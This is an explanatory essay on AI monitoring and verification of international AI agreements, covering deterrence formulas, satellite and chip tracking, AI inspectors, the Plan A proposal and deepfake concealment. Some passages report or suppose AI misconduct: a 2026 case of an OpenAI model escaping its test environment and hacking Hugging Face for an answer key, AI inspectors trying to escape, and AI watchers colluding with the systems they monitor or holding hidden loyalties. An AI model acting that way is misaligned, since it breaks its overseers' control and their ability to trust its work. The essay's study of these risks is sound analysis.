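# Does AI Monitoring Do More to Help Rivals Cooperate or to Help Them Hide?

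## What monitoring has to do for an agreement to hold

Two rival states may both gain if each holds back from something dangerous, such as testing nuclear weapons or building a much more powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system. They may still fail to agree, because each fears that the other will promise restraint and carry on in secret. Agreements between rivals therefore depend heavily on what each side can find out about the other. Governments can use AI to search satellite images, trade records and sensor readings for signs of cheating, but a government that is cheating can also use it to remove or disguise those signs. AI may also be what the rivals want to limit, and it may be valuable enough to tempt them to cheat.

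The leading case today is a possible agreement between the United States and China on AI development. In September 2026 the two governments proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Two months later President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the agreement and added that American AI laboratories needed to keep their technological lead (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how the commitment will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and an outsider has no obvious way to check it.

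Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed that Washington and Beijing lead a group of countries in limiting how large AI training runs can be. Their proposal centres on verification because the parties do not trust each other. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026). The signatories believe those tools do not yet exist, according to a summary by SiliconANGLE (2026).

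### The terms

Monitoring means collecting and analysing information about what another actor does, such as counting the trucks that enter a rival's missile base. Verification means using monitoring to judge whether an actor is keeping a specific commitment, such as a treaty limit on the number of missiles at that base. United Nations bodies also define verification as a judgement, and *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) adopts their wording. The history of nuclear arms control supports this definition.

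In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) retells the episode as a lesson for AI. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected a government's view of how much doubt it could accept and how much spying it would have to tolerate in return, and neither came from a seismologist's calculation. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

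Unilateral monitoring, known in treaties as national technical means, needs no consent from the watched party. A seismograph in another country is one example. For AI, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists several equivalents: looking from above for the appearance and heat of data centres, watching for unusual power consumption, and tracking AI hardware through customs data. Cooperative monitoring, such as the inspections that Khrushchev and Washington haggled over, requires the watched party's permission. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements describes inspectors who visit data centres to count the chips, check them for tampering and set up cameras, perhaps under an arrangement like that of the START nuclear treaty.

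Concealment is hiding an activity, or disguising it as something else, so that monitoring misses or misreads it. A famous example from the test-ban debate was setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity, which muffles the seismic signal. The physics was sound, but there was a long dispute over how many states could do it in practice, in what geology, and at what risk of being given away by other signs.

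The last term is competitive transition, a period in which rivals race for a technology that could permanently change the balance of power. The United States and China would be in one if they were racing to build AI so capable that the first to build it could never lose the lead. Nobody knows whether AI will be that decisive, and the prospects for an agreement depend heavily on what the two governments believe. Daley argues that if neither expects a small lead to last, both may value an agreement that only warns each of what the other is building. If a lead might become permanent, the side that is ahead has little reason to accept monitoring.

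### When cheating does not pay

How good does monitoring have to be? Game theorists have worked on this since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies. The simplest version needs three quantities. Let G be what an actor gains by cheating undetected, L what it loses if the other side detects the cheating, and p the chance of detection. Count compliance as zero, so that gains and losses are relative to keeping the agreement. A cheat then gets G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, which makes the expected value of cheating

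(1 − p)G − pL.

The actor does better by complying when this is below zero. Rearranged, that means

p > G / (G + L).

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition in terms of the chance that a violation goes unnoticed, and applies the reasoning to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. A fare dodger pays nothing if no inspector comes and the fine if one does, so buying a ticket is cheaper on average only when the chance of a check exceeds the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, checking slightly more than one passenger in twenty is enough to make a calculating passenger buy a ticket.

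If the prize for cheating on a treaty between states is modest, with G = 10 and L = 40, the threshold is 10/50, so a cheater loses on average whenever the chance of detection is above 20%. The agreement can therefore hold even if the other side misses nearly four in five violations. A larger prize would raise the threshold if everything else stayed the same.

| Gain from undetected cheating (G) | Loss if detected (L) | Chance of detection must exceed |
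|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 20% |
| 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 360 | 40 | 90% |
| 3,960 | 40 | 99% |
| 360 | 1,440 | 20% |

At G = 360, monitors have to catch more than nine violations in ten. The units are arbitrary and nobody has measured G for advanced AI, so the overall pattern matters more than the particular figures. A decisive prize pushes the required chance of detection towards certainty, and each further step tends to cost more than the one before. The alternative, shown in the table's last row, is a larger penalty. For 20% detection to be enough when G is 360, the loss has to rise in proportion to the prize, from 40 to 1,440, a 36-fold increase.

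An old American rating scale helps interpret these thresholds. In 1979 the US Secretary of Defense, Harold Brown, described how the intelligence community graded its ability to detect treaty violations. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) gives the grades. A 90% to 100% chance of detection counted as "high confidence", and a 10% to 50% chance as "low". Much of the "low" range would be enough to deter a violation for the modest prize, but deterring one for the prize of 360 would require "high confidence".

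The formula leaves out a lot. Deterrence depends on the would-be cheat's own estimate of p, which is why Mittelsteadt thinks even an imperfect system can help, as long as an evader cannot be sure of escaping discovery. L depends on what the other side can and will do in response, and it includes the benefits of the agreement that the cheat loses. L may be close to zero if detection comes only after the breakout time, which is the time a violator needs to gain an advantage that others cannot undo. Paul Nitze, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense whom Mittelsteadt quotes, included this time limit in his definition of effective verification, which requires the other side to detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the cheat its benefit.

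The condition concerns only whether an actor keeps an agreement once it has one. The actor must also want the agreement and accept the monitoring that comes with it. It may refuse the monitoring because the information that proves its compliance can also expose its weaknesses (the transparency-security trade-off).

### What an alarm is worth

So far p has been the only measure of quality, but O'Neill shows why it is not enough. An inspector who declares a violation however weak the evidence is will catch every cheat, but will also accuse every innocent party, and the treaty will soon collapse. Monitoring therefore also has to be judged by its false-alarm rate, which is the chance of an alarm when the other side is complying. With a given set of instruments, the detection and false-alarm rates rise and fall together, because both depend on how much evidence the government requires before making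 an accusation.

Suppose a government believes, before seeing the latest evidence, that there is a 5% chance its rival is cheating. Its monitoring system raises an alarm in 90% of cases where the rival is cheating and in 10% of cases where the rival is complying. Out of 1,000 cases, the rival cheats in 50, and the system raises 45 correct alarms. The rival complies in the other 950, and the system raises 95 false alarms. Of the 140 alarms, 45 are correct, or about 32%, so a system rated "high confidence" on the 1979 scale would be wrong about two times out of three when it raised an alarm.

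In general, with r for the prior chance of cheating and α for the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is genuine is

rp / (rp + (1 − r)α).

In this example, raising the detection rate p from 90% to 99% increases the share of alarms that are genuine only from 32% to 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1%, with p still at 90%, increases it to about 83%. The false-alarm rate has the larger effect because most of the watched parties are innocent.

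A government's prior belief about its rival matters just as much. If it already thought the rival was as likely to cheat as not, it would take the original alarm to mean a 90% chance of guilt. O'Neill argues that in the American quarrels over Soviet compliance in the 1980s, two groups could look at identical intelligence, reason correctly and reach opposite conclusions because they had started from different beliefs about the Soviet Union. They could also differ over whether to accuse. A government that sees little benefit in a treaty and great danger in a violation will accuse on thinner evidence than one that badly wants to keep the treaty.

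False alarms weaken deterrence too. If each one costs an innocent party F, in sanctions or embarrassment or an extra inspection, then compliance is no longer worth zero but −αF, and the condition becomes

p > (G + αF) / (G + L).

This is Avenhaus's result in different notation. With G = 10, L = 40, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a loss of 20 per false alarm, the threshold rises from 20% to 24%. The increase is small here, but a state has less reason to comply if it expects to be blamed whatever it does.

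Two further results are more surprising. The first, which gives O'Neill's paper its title, is that an alarm from a better system may be less believable than one from a worse system, because the better system deters some violations and so lowers the prior chance of cheating. Suppose the improved system detects 95% of violations with 5% false alarms, and this lowers the chance of cheating from 5% to 1%. Only about 16% of alarms would then be genuine, half the earlier figure, although the system is better on both counts and the rival is cheating less. Officials in the Reagan administration wanted verification that left as little ambiguity as possible. O'Neill thinks this was the wrong target, and the example supports him. A government should care more about how much cheating goes on and what it can do about it than about how sure it feels after an alarm.

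An agreement also depends on the inspector's own incentives. If inspections are burdensome, through false alarms or otherwise, an inspector who expects compliance is tempted to stop inspecting, and then cheating becomes worthwhile again. In Avenhaus's model, full compliance is not a stable outcome in that case unless the inspector can credibly commit in advance to keep inspecting. Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, found a related paradox: the better the verification technology, the less often states will use it. One reason is that better checks can achieve the same chance of detection with fewer inspections. If the target is a 20% chance of detection, an inspector whose checks catch half of all violations must check 40% of the time, but one whose checks catch every violation needs to check only 20% of the time.

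### Where AI enters

AI can alter every quantity in these formulas. It can raise p if automated analysis finds a suspicious building among millions of satellite images, or lower it if a developer learns to get the same result from fewer chips, which are easier to hide. The false-alarm rate could fall as software gets better at telling harmless activity from forbidden activity, or rise because more sensitive instruments register small events that once went unnoticed. G grows if AI becomes more decisive. L might grow if clearer evidence persuades more countries to join in a punishment, or shrink if the cheat's new technology protects it from retaliation.

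Better monitoring alone therefore does not determine whether an agreement will hold. Suppose that AI doubles the chance of detection from 30% to 60%, but over the same years raises the prize for cheating from 10 to 360, with L still at 40. The agreement is safe at first, because the 30% chance of detection is above the 20% threshold, but it fails by the end because the threshold has risen to 90% and the chance of detection only to 60%.

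Daley distinguishes between AI as the subject of an agreement, as the tool that monitors it, and as a means of better evasion.

How easily an AI agreement can be monitored depends on what it limits. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute (processing power, which developers house in large data centres), and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that this physical bulk makes compute easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The Trump-Xi commitment is among the hardest to monitor. As Mittelsteadt observes, algorithms run invisibly, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a person or a program controls a weapon.

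AI can be used to monitor things that have nothing to do with AI. The same kind of image analysis could be used to look for missile silos, illegal fishing boats or undeclared data centres, so evidence from older fields such as arms control and fisheries can tell us something about how AI monitoring might work between Washington and Beijing.

Developers can evade an agreement in several ways, which call for different remedies. If a developer builds a secret data centre, monitors have to find it. If it splits one large training run among many firms or countries, monitors may see every piece and still have to work out that the pieces belong together. More efficient algorithms could let a developer openly stay under an agreed limit on compute and still produce the kind of system that the limit was supposed to prevent. Even perfect detection of violations would not stop this, because the developer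 would have broken no rule.

Researchers disagree about whether AI monitoring will help rivals reach agreements. Some think it makes agreements possible between rivals who could not otherwise trust each other. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) supports this view, arguing that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can tell who is complying. Others think AI favours the side that hides, much as O'Neill saw new weapons repeatedly cancel out improvements in verification. Daley argues that better monitoring can itself prevent agreement, because a tool that reveals more cheating also reveals more of the secrets a rival has good reason to keep.

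## The case that AI monitoring makes agreements possible

The most optimistic view of AI monitoring comes from people who design verification systems or write plans for slowing AI development. Their argument has four steps.

1. Some agreements would leave both rivals better off, and what blocks them is that neither side can trust the other to comply.
2. AI makes monitoring cheaper and more complete.
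3. A large AI project leaves many independent traces, so a government that wants to hide one has to hide all of them.
4. Cheating therefore becomes too risky under more kinds of agreement, and rivals can enforce deals that they once had to refuse.

In the deterrence formula, steps 2 and 3 raise the chance of detection (p), but step 4 also depends on the prize for cheating (G) and the penalty (L). The most developed version of the argument, a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*, aims to change all three.

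### Distrust as the obstacle

Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published Plan A in July 2026. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he described how distrust could block a deal. Suppose Washington and Beijing both want an agreement, but smugglers have brought many AI chips into China and even the Chinese government does not know where they are. Washington notices the gap in the count and suspects a secret project. Beijing has no such project but cannot prove it, so the deal fails. Kokotajlo concludes that, for making a deal, it matters more that China knows where its chips are than that the United States does.

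Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that distrust already shapes policy. Lawmakers in Washington and officials in Beijing appear to have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. The United States also restricts exports of advanced chips to whole countries. With a reliable way to check how buyers use the chips, it could block only military uses.

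*What is a singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) makes a more general argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a world government. He argues that some coordination problems may have no solution while many independent agencies share the top level, and that a singleton could solve them. He counts better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, among the technologies that might help create one. A treaty between two states falls far short of a singleton, but it would also depend on nobody being able to defect unseen. Bostrom allows that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and surveillance would help a bad one as much as a good one.

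Agreement on AI may not get easier with time. In an online forum debate, some people expected it to get easier as more of the world accepted the danger and as the technology for monitoring developers improved. Others expected more well-funded teams to join the race, and impressive AI systems to make the potential rewards obvious to everyone. They also pointed out that building something takes only enough willing people, while preventing something valuable from being built takes compliance from nearly everyone. Better monitoring helps secure that compliance, but it does not reduce the number of teams in the race or the rewards they expect.

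The rivals may not want an agreement, in which case reducing their distrust would not help. Kokotajlo accepts that China probably does not want one today. He thinks its leaders do not take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and expect to prevail in the long run, so having no deal suits them. But he expects that either belief could change. Alarming incidents might persuade them of the danger, or they might decide that the American advantage in compute will keep them behind. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that an enforced tie would then be in their favour. Kokotajlo also says that his group has run about 100 war games, and that in a fair number of them, though not most, the players acting for the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, usually too late. This is weak evidence about governments,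 because players in a game give up nothing by agreeing.

### What AI adds to watching

Korda recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026) that sixteen years ago, the best images most satellite companies sold could show an aircraft on a runway but not its type. Several companies now sell images sharp enough to show people, and some satellite fleets can photograph the whole globe every day at a resolution of 50 centimetres. Daily images of the Earth's land surface at that resolution contain about 600 trillion pixels, far more than human analysts could look at.

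Radar satellites also work at night and through cloud. The satellite sends out pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes into one picture. When the satellite repeats its path, software compares the new picture with the old one to find what has changed. In one of Korda's examples, an ordinary photograph shows only that a road leads into a facility, while the radar comparison shows that something, perhaps heavy vehicles, disturbed the road between the two dates. Korda says these comparisons are now very detailed because of AI-based detection software and sharper commercial images.

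People made the best-known recent discovery from satellite images. In 2021 Korda's colleague Hans Kristensen used a short clip from Chinese state media to find a missile training area where builders had covered new silos with inflatable domes. The domes kept out the desert weather and hid the work from satellites, but they were also distinctive. Within a month researchers had used them to find three more fields with room for 320 silos. Software trained to recognize such domes could run the same search across a continent every day.

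AI can also combine clues that are too weak to act on separately. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5% chance that an industrial site hides a data centre. The site uses an unusual amount of power, which is true of 60% of sites that hide one and 20% of sites that do not. The clue triples the odds, from 1:19 to 3:19, which raises the probability to 14%. A second independent clue of the same strength raises it to 32%, a third to 59% and a fifth to 93%. Software can easily collect such clues and update the odds for thousands of sites, which would be tedious for people.

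Multiplying the weights of several clues works only if the clues are independent. High power use, waste heat and new cooling equipment are almost a single clue, because a steelworks could produce all three. An automated system that treated them as separate would wrongly identify many steelworks as the kind of site it was looking for.

The most novel proposal is an AI inspector. A human inspector who reads a rival's training code will remember some of it, but the operators of an AI inspector can erase it when it has finished. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a mutually trusted AI system could evaluate a country's models without leaking their secrets. The full procedure would go roughly as follows:

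1. The two governments agree on a model to act as inspector and on what it has to decide, such as whether a new AI system passes a safety test.
2. They load the inspector and the secret material onto a small computing cluster whose security both have confirmed.
3. The inspector reads what it needs, runs tests and follows up anything odd.
4. One answer leaves the cluster: compliant or not compliant.
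5. The operators wipe the machine's memory, including the inspector.

Engineers are already working on several of the parts. Baker and colleagues describe clusters that let a lot of information in and very little out, and they think AI agents could do the testing with less risk to secrets than human testers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper, includes memory wiping among its defences.

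The secrets are safe because the answer is so short. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, while a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits. Even a thousand answers could not reveal a useful part of it. This limit also lets the visiting side keep its individual tests secret, so the host cannot prepare for them. But a single bit can be valuable if it reveals whether a weapon works, so the host still has to approve the question.

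Both sides must also believe that the AI inspector has no hidden loyalty to the other side, and the cluster must keep both the inspector and the secrets from getting out. The inspector could well try to escape. 80,000 Hours recounts how an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment in 2026 and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key.

The main objection to the second step is that much of this equipment does not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart themselves wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. They reply that on-site inspections, which could begin at once, can often substitute for missing technology.

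Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that devices to monitor traffic between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building a pilot system to re-run declared work. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification equipment and publishes the results, including the failures. This work makes it fairly believable that monitoring will be cheap, but the claim that it will be complete is weaker. Where the technology is missing, monitoring would require more intrusive access, which a rival is more likely to refuse.

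### The traces of a large project

Training a leading AI model takes chips, electricity, buildings and staff, and different people hold the records of each, so a cheat who falsifies the electricity bills still has to explain the chip purchases. The chips come from very few places, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

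Outsiders can already follow some of these traces. The research institute Epoch AI uses satellite images, building permits and other local documents to map American data centres and list their costs, power output and owners, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* builds on that work and recommends satellite images as one verification method among several. Analysts studying China, where Korda calls secrecy the norm, would probably have fewer documents to compare with the images.

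Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Covert data centres may be hard to find, and there may be no single large building to look for, because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. But chips pass through a narrow supply chain where inspectors can count them. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress sits in large data centres that governments could declare.

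A project might not need to be large, however. In the debate under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one critic argued that researchers will probably discover a learning algorithm so efficient that a superhuman system would need only modest hardware. Customs records and satellite images would then reveal very little.

Kokotajlo answers such worries by arguing that the same assumption makes the present situation even more alarming. If a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years on a tiny share of the world's compute, the leading companies could get there in months with the compute they have now. This is a good reason to prefer a deal to an open race, but it does not answer the objection to the third step, because under a slowdown the declared projects would be holding back while the hidden one would not.

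Baker and colleagues concede more. Because chips and algorithms keep improving, they do not think verification can prevent violations forever at any fixed amount of compute. Verification would instead monitor the most advanced systems, giving others time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread.

### Six layers of verification

Finding the chips does not reveal what they are used for. Verification also has to establish that declared work took place as declared, that this work obeys the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues, who set out these four tasks, describe six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Each layer could in principle handle all four tasks on its own.

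| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Rivals may not trust the chip supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips, for comparison with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Analysis probably needs separate trusted clusters |
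| Whistleblower programmes | Staff get protection and incentives to report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

To go undetected, a cheat has to get past every layer. If each of the six layers had an independent 40% chance of catching a violation, they would have a 95% chance of catching it together. But if each also had a 5% false-alarm rate, an innocent country would set off at least one alarm 26% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore want a gradual response to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification and moving, if necessary, to a focused investigation or a temporary pause of the data centre.

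The four tasks do not back one another up in this way, because a cheat needs to beat the verifier at only one of them and will choose the easiest. If the layers together would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, a sensible cheat will build a hidden data centre, and the system will be only 30% effective however many checks are added on declared work.

Much research remains unfinished. For the chip layer, engineers need ways to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design and to identify what software it is running, even when the owner has disguised it. For network taps, they need an analysis method that can show a cluster ran only the declared work. For sensors, they need better predictions of how much power a task should use, along with tests for data and code built to fool the checks. Baker and colleagues also call for tamper-proof enclosures,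 trusted clusters, pilot programmes and teams that try to break the designs. Until there is substantial progress, they expect that a cheat could probably get around all three technical layers. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

Harack and colleagues at Oxford reach a similarly conditional verdict in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They describe workable ways to verify some AI agreements, but expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. The Trump-Xi commitment may well involve such devices, so it would face a political obstacle as well as the technical one. The paper also explains why negative claims are harder to prove. A country can prove that it ran a safety test by producing the test, but to prove that it trained no secret model, it has to account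 for everything else it did.

Finally, they conclude that research and policy now can make later agreements easier by lowering the cost of verification and easing security concerns. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, similarly recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

### Plan A

Plan A combines many of these ideas in a single regime. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China begin by declaring their computing facilities and pausing all new training. They take joint control of new chips by telling the few designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both countries check that they comply. Next they trace existing chips through sales records. Alexander reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of them. These chips go to licensed data centres, or "whitesites",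 where each side's auditors check that the monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Training then resumes under common rules. According to 80,000 Hours, the first equipment would cost several billion dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

Plan A can work without catching every cheat. If nearly all compute is monitored, the remainder should be too small for a secret project to overtake the declared ones, at least for some years, so cheating gains little. This makes G small enough for a moderate p to deter cheating. The plan also raises L, because each country would be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. Whether this works depends on what a covert project could do with the leftover chips, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about that.

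Plan A's other unusual feature is "total research transparency". Companies would publish their training methods, their algorithms and a live record of the activity in their research data centres. Customer conversations would stay private. Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) would also stay private, because a covert project could use them and anyone holding them could remove the safeguards.

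Kokotajlo prefers a live record to periodic audits because researchers could misbehave between audits, and an auditor might not recognise dangerous work that a company had disguised as harmless safety research. Rival companies and foreign governments reading the record would notice misbehaviour sooner and be better able to recognise disguised work.

*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a researcher at the evaluation group METR, supports this from experience. METR had to justify each question it put to AI companies by showing how it related to a particular risk, so it could not look for problems that nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a small group inside METR could discuss all the material. With open research, outsiders would not need to know in advance what to ask. They would also have a better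 chance of spotting a secret loyalty that a company had trained into its AI, which a country would worry about before trusting an AI inspector. But companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China, so the author expects the world will probably have to settle for outside audits.

AI systems would also inspect one another. In Plan A, systems from other companies and countries watch everything an advanced AI does and refer anything suspicious to people. This has one advantage over watching human officials, which is that investigators can copy an AI system and run it through the same temptation thousands of times, changing a detail each time. The watchers could still share a flaw or cooperate with the system they are watching, so the plan calls for training them independently.

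Scher and Thiergart discuss a related idea, building AI systems that refuse to help break international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but could be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

Plan A also relies on reliable lie detection for people, as Bostrom did. If such tests existed, a leader who refused one would need an excuse. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, gives about a 70% chance that lie detection will be reliable in time, but notes that AI will still be weak at enforcing agreements when the deal has to start.

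Even excellent monitoring might not make the agreement last. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. He adds that each side must still trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware and the other side's promise not to use inspections for spying, so the system is not really "trustless".

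Designers can partly answer the objection about hardware. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya says they have mostly converged on an approach that does not require trust in either side's chips. Kokotajlo replies that the reasons for staying in the agreement grow stronger every year, because a collapse would destroy more and more of both economies' computing power. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critic pressed the team on how the two countries would settle disputes. One of the plan's authors invited better proposals and argued that muddling through case by case would be significantly better than having no deal. But the threat of mutual loss keeps a country in the agreement only while it expects to lose more from a collapse than it could gain by winning the race.

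## The case that AI helps the side that hides

The designers of Plan A expect that a large secret project could not cover all its tracks. Many of the people who expect AI to favour concealment come from military analysis or espionage, and their starting point is that the state with something to hide will have AI too. The case has four arguments:

1. AI makes convincing false evidence cheap, so more data need not mean more knowledge.
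2. An opponent who studies the software that sorts images and signals can learn to fool it.
3. Automation reduces the number of people who must know a secret, and so the number who might reveal it.
4. The same AI tools help a state watch its own staff and catch foreign agents.

All four would lower the chance of detection (p). False evidence could also lower the penalty (L), because a cheat who can cast doubt on the proof is harder to punish.

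### False evidence

For about a day in July 2026, people could zoom in on a place in Google Earth, type a description and get a satellite image of something that was not there. Korda used the tool to put a fake Russian missile silo next to a real one, and published the pair in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). Google paused the tool after journalists, human rights advocates and analysts objected (Brumfiel, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026).

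More images help only an analyst who knows which ones to trust. Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, makes this point in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), a book about AI and nuclear war. In *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of the book, Lin (2025) explains that an analyst with data of uncertain quality needs a theory of what to ignore, and that this theory has to come from outside the data. Collecting more data does not provide that theory, because the analyst cannot be sure of the new data either.

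Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is cheating. Then a photograph of a forbidden building appears. Such a photograph would appear in 90% of cases where the rival is cheating and 1% of cases where it is complying, so the probability of cheating rises to 83%. Now suppose that forgers would produce the same photograph in 20% of cases, whether or not the rival was cheating. It would then appear in 92% of cheating cases and 21% of complying cases, and would raise the probability of cheating only to 19%. The possibility of forgery weakens the evidence this much even if this particular photograph is real.

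The same doubt can lead people to reject genuine evidence. In 2026 Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of small, freshly dug graves after an American strike on a school. Some opposition accounts called the photograph AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was real. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) point out in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that the Iranian state had itself long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication.

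Forged images online are unlikely to fool a government that has its own satellites, and Korda accepts that such images alone are unlikely to start wars or influence targeting. But they can make it harder for that government to persuade its allies, who have to take its word if they cannot inspect the original image, and sanctions usually need allies. Forged images therefore threaten L more than p.

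False signals can lower p directly, because the monitoring side's own equipment collects them. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA case officer (someone who recruits and runs foreign agents), imagines a country that generates ten fake phone calls for every real one worth overhearing. If analysts could not tell the calls apart, only one in eleven of those they studied would be genuine. Software that removed 90% of the fakes but also lost 10% of the real calls would raise the genuine share to 47%, so most of the remaining calls would still be fake. The article appeared in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, but the views are Mulligan's own.

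The obvious objection is that analysts can check one source against another. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site that was hidden under repeated squares of fake trees on one map service but clearly visible on others. During the Iran war, the Tehran Times, a state-linked newspaper, shared an image supposedly showing a wrecked American naval headquarters in Bahrain. Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reports that analysts matched it to a genuine photograph from February 2025 with the same vehicles parked in the same places. Satellite executives make the same argument more generally in ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, but their companies sell the imagery used for such checks.

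These fakes were clumsy, and nobody can count the ones good enough to go undetected. A second source also has to be available, and DW reports that many commercial providers restricted public access to sharp images during the Iran war, just as the fakes multiplied. Researchers still lack good data for training software to find the altered part of a satellite image, according to *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026). But a government with its own satellite can still photograph a suspicious building again next week, so the objection is stronger than the reply for large things that stay where they are.

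Mulligan's remedy for the noise is more human spying. An agent inside the country might know which calls really took place but not what was said, and interception could then supply the words. He expects human sources to become more important for two other reasons. As AI makes good technical collection cheap for everyone, that collection gives no country much of an edge, so an extra human source is worth more. AI may also make electronic messages harder to trust or keep secret, which would make meeting in person more useful.

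Mulligan admits that human sources can also use AI to lie. A language model can help an agent invent plausible reports, or help someone with no access pose as a source. He still expects human reporting to hold up better than intercepted signals, because a case officer can test a source over a long time. He therefore accepts that false evidence will be easy to produce, but does not conclude that the hider wins. His argument requires people who know the secret and can reach a foreign officer, and automation and surveillance threaten both conditions.

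### Fooling the software

Monitoring the whole planet every day requires software trained on examples to recognise things like missile launchers or data centres. A hider who knows what the software has learned can try to make it misclassify objects. According to Singer and Graham's *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (2025), China's armed forces already train for this under the name "counter-AI warfare".

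Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argue that the hider has a lasting advantage in knowledge. The hiding state can rehearse a deception using complete data on its own forces, while its rival has only noisy, incomplete and possibly false data. Software for spotting fakes does not fully solve this, because it needs genuine examples for comparison, which the hider can keep scarce. Geist and Blumenthal call an automated planner of such deceptions a "fog of war machine".

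RAND has also published the best evidence against this argument. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks designed to make military software overlook an object. They found many of these attacks infeasible in the field, although academic papers had made them look like a constant danger. The attacker has to know too much about the target system and has no practical way to deliver the attack. Combining different kinds of sensor reduces the risk further, according to RAND's summary. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also warns that attacks described in academic papers may fail in real conditions, but it cites the RAND study, so it adds little independent support.

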